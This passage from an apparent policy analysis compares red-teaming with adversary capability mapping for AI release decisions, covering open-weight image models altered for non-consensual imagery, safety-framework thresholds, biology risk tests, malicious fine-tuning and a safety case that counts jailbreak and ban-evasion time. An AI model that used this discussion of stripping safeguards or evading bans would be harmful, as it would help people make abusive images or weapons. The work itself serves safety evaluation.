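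A child in glasses is a much simpler subject than CSAM, so the 12-prompt figure is not an estimate for abuse images. The researchers expect that models trained on larger collections would need fewer prompts for the proxy, because more pictures of children would get past the filter. The finding about altered models is probably more general, since it held for both collections and for the Pokémon.

### Why a passed test doesn't carry over

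A red team that tests an open-weight model as released measures what people can get from it with prompts. In the Pokémon experiment, the success rate went from zero to 87%, which shows how little such a test may reveal about altered versions. Similarly, a newly released model can't draw a private woman who wasn't in its training images, so it would pass any test that asked for her by name. That result would still be correct for the released model after someone had made an adaptor to generate images of her.

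People who run a model themselves can remove its safeguards. If a developer reports a very low attack success rate for its own website but also publishes the model's parameters, the rate applies only to people who use the website.

Developers could alter their own models before release and test the altered versions, as Wang and colleagues recommend. If nearly every open image model failed, the test would barely distinguish between them. Measuring how much work the alteration took might be more informative. Creţu and colleagues suggest that altering an open-weight model for abuse should take about as much effort as training one from scratch, and current models fall far short of that standard.

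### Marginal risk in six steps

Hawkins and colleagues counted tools, and the IWF counted images, but neither measured how much abuse would have happened without open-weight models. The framework that Kapoor and colleagues built around marginal risk is a way of approaching that question. It has six steps, which they applied to intimate images in 2024:

| Step | What they found for intimate images |
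|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Individuals and online groups make pictures of people they know and of public figures |
| Describe the risk without open models | People had long used Photoshop, and a bot on the messaging app Telegram had made over 100,000 sexualised pictures of women |
| Describe the existing defences | Platforms can take down known images, but the software for making them had already spread widely |
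| Look for evidence of added risk | Users can alter open models to depict a chosen person, and people without skill can then use the result |
| Ask how easily society could defend itself | Stopping the spread of general image models is mostly infeasible, but acting against models made for abuse is feasible |
| State the uncertainties | Models already released will stay in use, and abuse may move to small or encrypted platforms |

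Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models posed "considerable marginal risk" for non-consensual intimate images and that defending against it looked hard. They judged the added risk low for finding software vulnerabilities, partly because defenders can use the tools too. An image model, by contrast, does little to protect the person it depicts.

The conclusion about intimate images rested on documented incidents and comparisons with older tools, not on an estimate of how many extra images people had made. Hawkins and colleagues later counted altered models and found that they had become plentiful, which strengthens the fourth step. Civitai's ban on models of real people offers some support for the fifth step because it showed that a host could act against them, although thousands reappeared elsewhere.

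Kapoor and colleagues warn that the framework is not enough to decide whether to release a model. It provides no way to weigh the added risk against the benefits, and it can't cover kinds of misuse that nobody has thought of.

### Whether existing tools excuse a new one

A developer might argue that a new image model adds almost no risk because anyone who wants a fake nude can already use a nudify app. This is a fair use of marginal risk if the people who would misuse the new model would otherwise have used the app. Critics object that the existence of these apps does not justify a new tool that makes abuse easier.

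Part of the objection is that small increases compound. Suppose ten companies release image models one after another, and each release increases the number of abusive images by 20%. Each company can truthfully call its contribution modest, but by the end there are about six times as many images as at the start. Each release also becomes part of the baseline for the next one.

If two free apps work equally well and every user of one would switch to the other, removing only one prevents no abuse, so the marginal risk of each is zero. Removing both would prevent all the abuse that depends on them. A company deciding alone is right to ask what its own restraint would achieve, but a legislature that can restrict both apps should compare the present situation with one in which neither exists. Kapoor and colleagues' framework allows this comparison because it accepts different baselines, including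 hypothetical ones.

Real tools also don't seem to be perfect substitutes. Nudify apps were already easy to find when Grok made millions of sexualised pictures in nine days, and Stable Diffusion had been available for two years when uploads to Civitai jumped after the release of Flux. Some of this activity may have replaced abuse that used older tools, but in both cases convenience or quality appears to have added to the total. A developer who claims that a model adds nothing should have evidence that users would switch to other tools without it, and the existence of those tools is weak evidence of that.

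A few open-weight models have become the main tools for making realistic non-consensual videos. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) argues that developers who openly release capable video models without curating the training data or adding safeguards "foreseeably contribute" to harm they could have reduced. The same pattern had already appeared with image models, which supports the claim that the harm was foreseeable. It is less certain that developers could have reduced it, because Creţu and colleagues found that filtering children out of the training data stopped working once someone altered the model. They did not test whether removing sexual material would work better.

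Even a safeguard that skilled users can remove may stop people who would only have acted on impulse. It could prevent a good deal of casual abuse if hosting sites, app stores and search engines make altered copies of the model hard to find, but it will prevent very little if a search leads straight to a free copy.

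## How each kind of assessment has served release decisions

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind describes two kinds of tests for a developer to run before releasing a model. Capability evaluations measure what the model can do, to find out whether it could do serious harm without safeguards. Red-teaming then checks whether the planned safeguards are good enough.

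Mapping comes before both other kinds of assessment. DeepMind first works out how an attacker could use a model to cause severe harm, then writes capability evaluations for the abilities the attacker would need. If the map omits an ability, the evaluations probably will too, and the company may release the model without safeguards against its misuse.

A developer can then argue for release in one of two ways. If the model does badly in the capability evaluations, the developer can argue that it is too weak to cause severe harm, even with poor safeguards. If the model does well, the developer has to use evidence from red-teaming to show that attackers can't get at its abilities. Because real attackers may put in more effort than its red team, DeepMind gives the team advantages, such as knowing exactly how the safeguards work or attacking a version with weaker ones. This makes a clean result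 more reassuring but harder to turn into a forecast, since nobody knows how many hours of an attacker's work such an advantage is worth. DeepMind acknowledges that relating red-team results to overall risk needs more research.

### Thresholds in 12 safety frameworks

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, fixed in advance, at which a developer commits to stronger safeguards or to withholding a model. Companies publish their thresholds in safety frameworks, their policies for managing catastrophic risks. They usually describe a threshold in words, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, and choose test scores to indicate when a model has reached it. The company therefore does part of the work of interpreting test results once, then checks each new model against the threshold.

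In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best framework on every criterion would score 54%.

Several of the criteria concern risk modelling, which means working out how a model's abilities could lead to harm. Meta scored highest on these, at 41%, followed by xAI at 31%. Meta's framework describes specific scenarios, such as a fully automated break-in at a well-defended company, and the abilities that would make each one possible. xAI's framework breaks the production of a biological or chemical weapon into five steps. But no company published the probability or severity of its scenarios, so outsiders can't use any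 of the frameworks to calculate how much risk a release would add.

The frameworks are no more precise about red-teaming. None commits the company to using red-team findings to improve its risk models, and none sets a measurable standard for safeguards, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. A company could therefore red-team a model without having said what result would stop its release. A meaningful standard would also have to specify the number of attempts and who or what judges whether an attempt succeeded.

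These scores measure what companies promise in writing, and their practice may be better or worse. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without the document reporting its test results, though it had committed in its framework to share them. They also assessed a version of Anthropic's policy that the company replaced in February 2026. SaferAI has a stake in the results because it builds risk models and helped write one of the frameworks, the company G42's. But it published the quotations behind each score, so readers can check the scoring.

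Some frameworks also let a company relax its standards if competitors have already released something similar. The version of Anthropic's policy that SaferAI assessed allowed for weaker safeguards in that case, on the grounds that the company's own release would add little risk. This is the marginal risk argument again, although small increases in risk can still compound.

### No threshold for intimate images

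None of the risk areas SaferAI found in the frameworks covers non-consensual intimate images or CSAM. Most companies track two to four areas, chosen from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over AI.

OpenAI's and xAI's definitions of severe harm would exclude most image abuse. OpenAI's refers to thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI's limit is more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. xAI published this limit in August 2025, months before Grok made millions of sexualised pictures, none of which would have counted towards it.

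This omission is deliberate. The frameworks are about catastrophes, and companies handle other harms through usage policies and routine tests. Anthropic, for example, reports its child safety tests separately from the evaluations tied to its thresholds. A bad result on those tests could still delay a release, but the company hasn't committed in advance to how bad it would have to be.

### Anthropic's biology thresholds

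Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it can replace the world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon.

Anthropic first activated stronger protections of this kind for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It says it did so as a precaution, because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people who have basic science training make a weapon. It has since treated its leading models as having CB-1 capabilities on similar grounds. This approach doesn't require an estimate of how many people would try to make a weapon, or how many would succeed.

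Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, places the model above CB-1 and below CB-2. This judgement relied heavily on a comparison with Claude Mythos 5.1, the version of Claude Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards. Opus 5.5's performance differed only modestly, and it still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5 and 5.1.

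Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 describes the underlying evidence. Experts worked with a version of the model without safeguards to develop catastrophic scenarios, then rated its help from 0 to 4, with 4 meaning insights that few experts in the world could provide. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists considered the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. Anthropic calls this exercise "expert red teaming", but it tested the model's abilities, not its safeguards, so it counts as mapping. The chemists' disagreement shows how much the result can depend on who takes part.

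In another exercise, five biologists with PhDs, each on a separate team, worked with experts in using language models. The teams had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from an engineered disease, a task that served as a legal proxy for weapons work. Two teams had specialists in plant disease and three had general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

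Anthropic accepts that the generalists largely made up for their lack of expertise. That sounds uncomfortably close to CB-2, but the specialists were not world-leading, and they still noticed technical problems that the model had missed. Five teams are also too few to measure the specialists' advantage. Even if the specialist teams had come first and second, chance alone would produce that result one time in ten.

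Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 fell short because it had few original ideas, showed poor strategic judgement, was too confident in its plans and made mistakes that only experts would catch. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, points out that the decision rests mostly on these failures in exercises with people. Outsiders can read Anthropic's account of the exercises, but they would need experts and access to a model without safeguards to repeat them.

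### Decisions between the thresholds

A model can fall short of CB-2 and still add considerable risk. Anthropic judged that the earlier Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

The wording of the threshold matters in such cases. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, Anthropic's definition of CB-2 used to focus on helping moderately resourced teams with expert support, and now focuses on whether a model can replace world-leading specialists. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but replacing a specialist seems harder than helping a team, so Mythos 5 might have been an even closer call under the old wording.

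Anthropic restricted Mythos 5's help with biology anyway. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* cites this as evidence that companies make many decisions before a model clearly crosses a threshold. It proposes intermediate warning levels based on how far a model reduces the bottlenecks in making a weapon. This is a good use of mapping because a company could respond to a large improvement at one difficult stage without having to claim that the model had replaced a specialist.

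Safeguards can also change after a release. In August 2026, Anthropic cut by about 85% the number of biology requests that Fable 5 blocked, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. It did so to stop blocking harmless work, and the filters still barred areas such as virology and toxicology. The change may have added very little risk if nearly all of the newly allowed requests were harmless, but red-teaming before the launch could not establish this because it tested the old filters.

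### Whether the tests would catch a sudden jump

Anthropic released its next model in two versions on 9 November 2026. Everyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The company again judged that the model had not reached CB-2.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with that decision. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), he quotes results from another exercise in which teams used the model to plan scientific work. Graders estimated that reproducing the plans without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no plan so far had scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

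Mowshowitz asks what higher score would have triggered the threshold. If Anthropic had said in advance that a feasibility score of 6 would count as strong evidence for CB-2, readers could tell that a 3 was well short of it. Without such a figure, they can't tell whether the margin was wide or narrow. Choosing one would be difficult because nobody knows what score in a 16-hour exercise corresponds to a working weapon.

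Mowshowitz also doubts that these tests would warn of a sudden jump in what people can do with a model. One reason to share that doubt is that a project can depend on several critical decisions, so a moderate improvement at each one can greatly raise the chance of getting them all right, as with Gemini's long sequences of commands. Testers who saw only failed projects might notice little progress until most of it had happened.

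Testing each decision separately would help, which is a reason to use mapping rather than grade only the final plan. But a jump could also come from users. If someone found a reliable way to compensate for the model's poor judgement, people could do much more with a model that had already passed its tests. The company would then need to repeat the exercises after release, using the methods users had discovered.

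### OpenAI's worst-case test

When a developer publishes a model's parameters, it can't add safeguards later, so it needs to know in advance what an altered copy could do. Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI made such copies itself. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, called malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI trained one copy on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking challenges.

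The altered copies did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its "High" threshold in both areas. The copies may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models, but they did not substantially advance what was available. OpenAI says these results contributed to its decision to release the models.

This was much more relevant to the decision than a test of refusals, because users could have removed the refusals. The comparison with o3 gave OpenAI a definite standard, but it was only as good as OpenAI's earlier judgement of o3. The comparison with other open-weight models estimated marginal risk, so it partly depended on what competitors had already released.

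OpenAI tested what its own researchers could make the models do in mid-2025. Attackers can keep the parameters for years and combine them with better training methods and tools, so the worst case may become more severe. The researchers tested the models' abilities, but did not run a trial of what people could do with the models or estimate how many people would try to misuse them.

### Moonshot's removal of hacking material

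Moonshot, a Chinese developer, tried to make an open-weight model less capable of hacking by removing material about cyberattacks from its training data, The Next Web reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for its predecessor. Moonshot published the model's parameters on 4 November 2026, according to Raschka (2026) in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*.

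The removal reversed only about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model. It looks more effective when measured by the share of the test that the model failed, which doubled from 9.5% to 19%. Which measure is more relevant depends on whether the model lost skills at a bottleneck or skills that criminals can easily get elsewhere. Unlike the overall score, a map of the attacks could help distinguish these cases.

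For an open-weight model, removing material makes more sense than relying on refusals. But someone could try to restore the missing skills by retraining the model, which worked on the filtered image models that Creţu and colleagues tested. Hacking skills may be harder to restore, but Moonshot would need a test like OpenAI's to find out.

Anthropic had more options with Opus 5.5 because it runs the model itself. In tests without the extra safeguards used in the released product, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests to coding and computer-use agents less often than any other model in the comparison. Anthropic could release the model despite this result because it relied on other safeguards, including filters that temporarily block more than they need to, as a margin against jailbreaks. The same result would have been more serious for an open-weight model, although even a good result would have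 provided little reassurance.

### A safety case that joins the two

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The example by Clymer and colleagues combines mapping with red-teaming. Experts first use threat models and capability evaluations to argue that a model could add serious risk only by helping novices along one route. The developer then uses red-teaming to argue that safeguards keep the risk from that route below a limit.

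The red team receives a set of requests that a novice on that route would need to make. A judge scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. Each tester's results are plotted as a curve showing how long it took to get a given number of requests answered. The developer doesn't ban the testers, because bans would leave them less time to look for weaknesses. A second team measures how long it takes to get round a ban, and the developer adds that time to the curves.

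Let *r* be the number of requests answered, *Q* the number a novice would make each week without safeguards, and *E(r)* the time spent evading safeguards to get *r* answers. Then

**chance of success with safeguards after (r ÷ Q + E(r)) weeks = chance without safeguards after (r ÷ Q) weeks**

In other words, a novice makes the same progress from the same answers but takes longer to get them. In this invented example, the safeguards double the time needed, and a third of novices give up at each point:

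| Novice gives up after | No model | Model without safeguards | Model with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 weeks | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 16 weeks | 0.5% | 3% | 1% |
| 24 weeks | 1% | 5% | 2% |
| Average chance of success | 0.5% | 3% | 1% |

With 20 attempts a year, the model without safeguards would add 0.5 successful attacks a year, and the safeguarded one 0.1. If the company's limit were 0.2, it could release only the safeguarded version. But if there were 60 attempts a year and the red team's result were the same, even the safeguarded version would add 0.3 and exceed the limit.

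The formula can also overstate how much safeguards reduce the risk. If evading them takes very long, the calculated chance of success can fall below the chance with no model at all. That would be accurate only if every novice kept struggling with the chatbot, but some would give up and use a search engine. A cautious developer should therefore never assume a lower chance of success than people would have without the model.

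The safety case also covers the period after release, when the red team keeps looking for weaknesses and the developer has a month to respond if the estimated risk is heading above the limit. Clymer and colleagues used illustrative numbers to simulate a universal jailbreak that suddenly defeated the safeguards. The risk took three months to exceed the limit because novices still needed time to use the model's answers, so a response within a month would have been in time.

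The argument depends on that delay. Clymer and colleagues say that such a case is hard to make when a few requests can do significant harm, or when the harm happens too quickly for the developer to respond. Both conditions apply to intimate images. The case is also hard to make for cyberattacks, because there are so many routes that testers can't easily choose a representative set of requests. The method is best suited to slow projects with a few well-understood routes, which may include some biological threats. It is of little use for an open-weight model, because users can remove the refusals.

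### Red-teaming and mapping compared

The two methods differ in what they need and in how they tend to go wrong:

| | Red-teaming | Adversary capability mapping |
|---|---|---|
| Question answered | Can someone with a given amount of skill and time get forbidden output? | Who could do what with this model that they couldn't do, or afford, before? |
| Inputs | A model or product, testers, requests and a judge | Records of attacks, capability tests, expert estimates and, ideally, trials with people |
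| Time | Hours to find one failure, months for a thorough search | Slow at first; later models need new measurements but can reuse much of the map |
| Typical error | Treating a clean result as proof of safety, or one success as a forecast of harm | Leaving out a route, or combining several poor guesses |
| Ease of outside checking | Fairly easy for a public product, hard for versions without safeguards | Easy to criticise if published, hard to check against real attacks |

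Red-teaming is more practical when a launch is close, because a serious failure gives the company something specific to fix and testers can try the same attack again afterwards. A map is more useful earlier, when the company can still decide what to leave out of the training data, whether to publish the parameters and which safeguards to build.

A developer could also misuse either method to justify a decision it has already made, by giving the red team too little time or choosing low estimates for the map. Low estimates are harder to notice, because a low estimate of the number of attackers can look as reasonable as a high one. Publishing the estimates before the capability tests would make them harder to adjust afterwards.

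### The better guide for each kind of misuse

For intimate images, red-teaming is the better guide to releasing a closed product. A generated image can cause harm with few further steps, so a high success rate when red-teamers try to produce such images is reason enough to delay a launch like Grok's, even if nobody can predict how many people will misuse the product. Mapping is the better guide for an open-weight image model, because the main danger comes from altered copies and the websites and apps that distribute them.

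For cyberattacks, mapping is the better guide to whether a model needs restrictions and which abilities matter most, because a count of harmful answers doesn't show which stages of an attack a model makes easier or whether criminals already have tools for them. Developers can measure the important stages directly by having people and models attack test networks, but they still need red-teaming to find out whether a filter or ban would stop anyone.

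Biological weapons are the hardest case. Mapping is a better guide than red-teaming to how dangerous a model could be, because a convincing answer is still far from a working weapon. But its estimates are too uncertain to rule out a catastrophe, so Anthropic already treats its leading models as able to help with known weapons. Once a company assumes this, its release decision depends mostly on whether the safeguards work, and red-teaming is the more useful evidence of that. If red-teaming reveals a serious failure, the company should fix it before releasing the model. A clean result is a weaker reason to release than a failure is to wait, especially if the company plans to publish the model's parameters.
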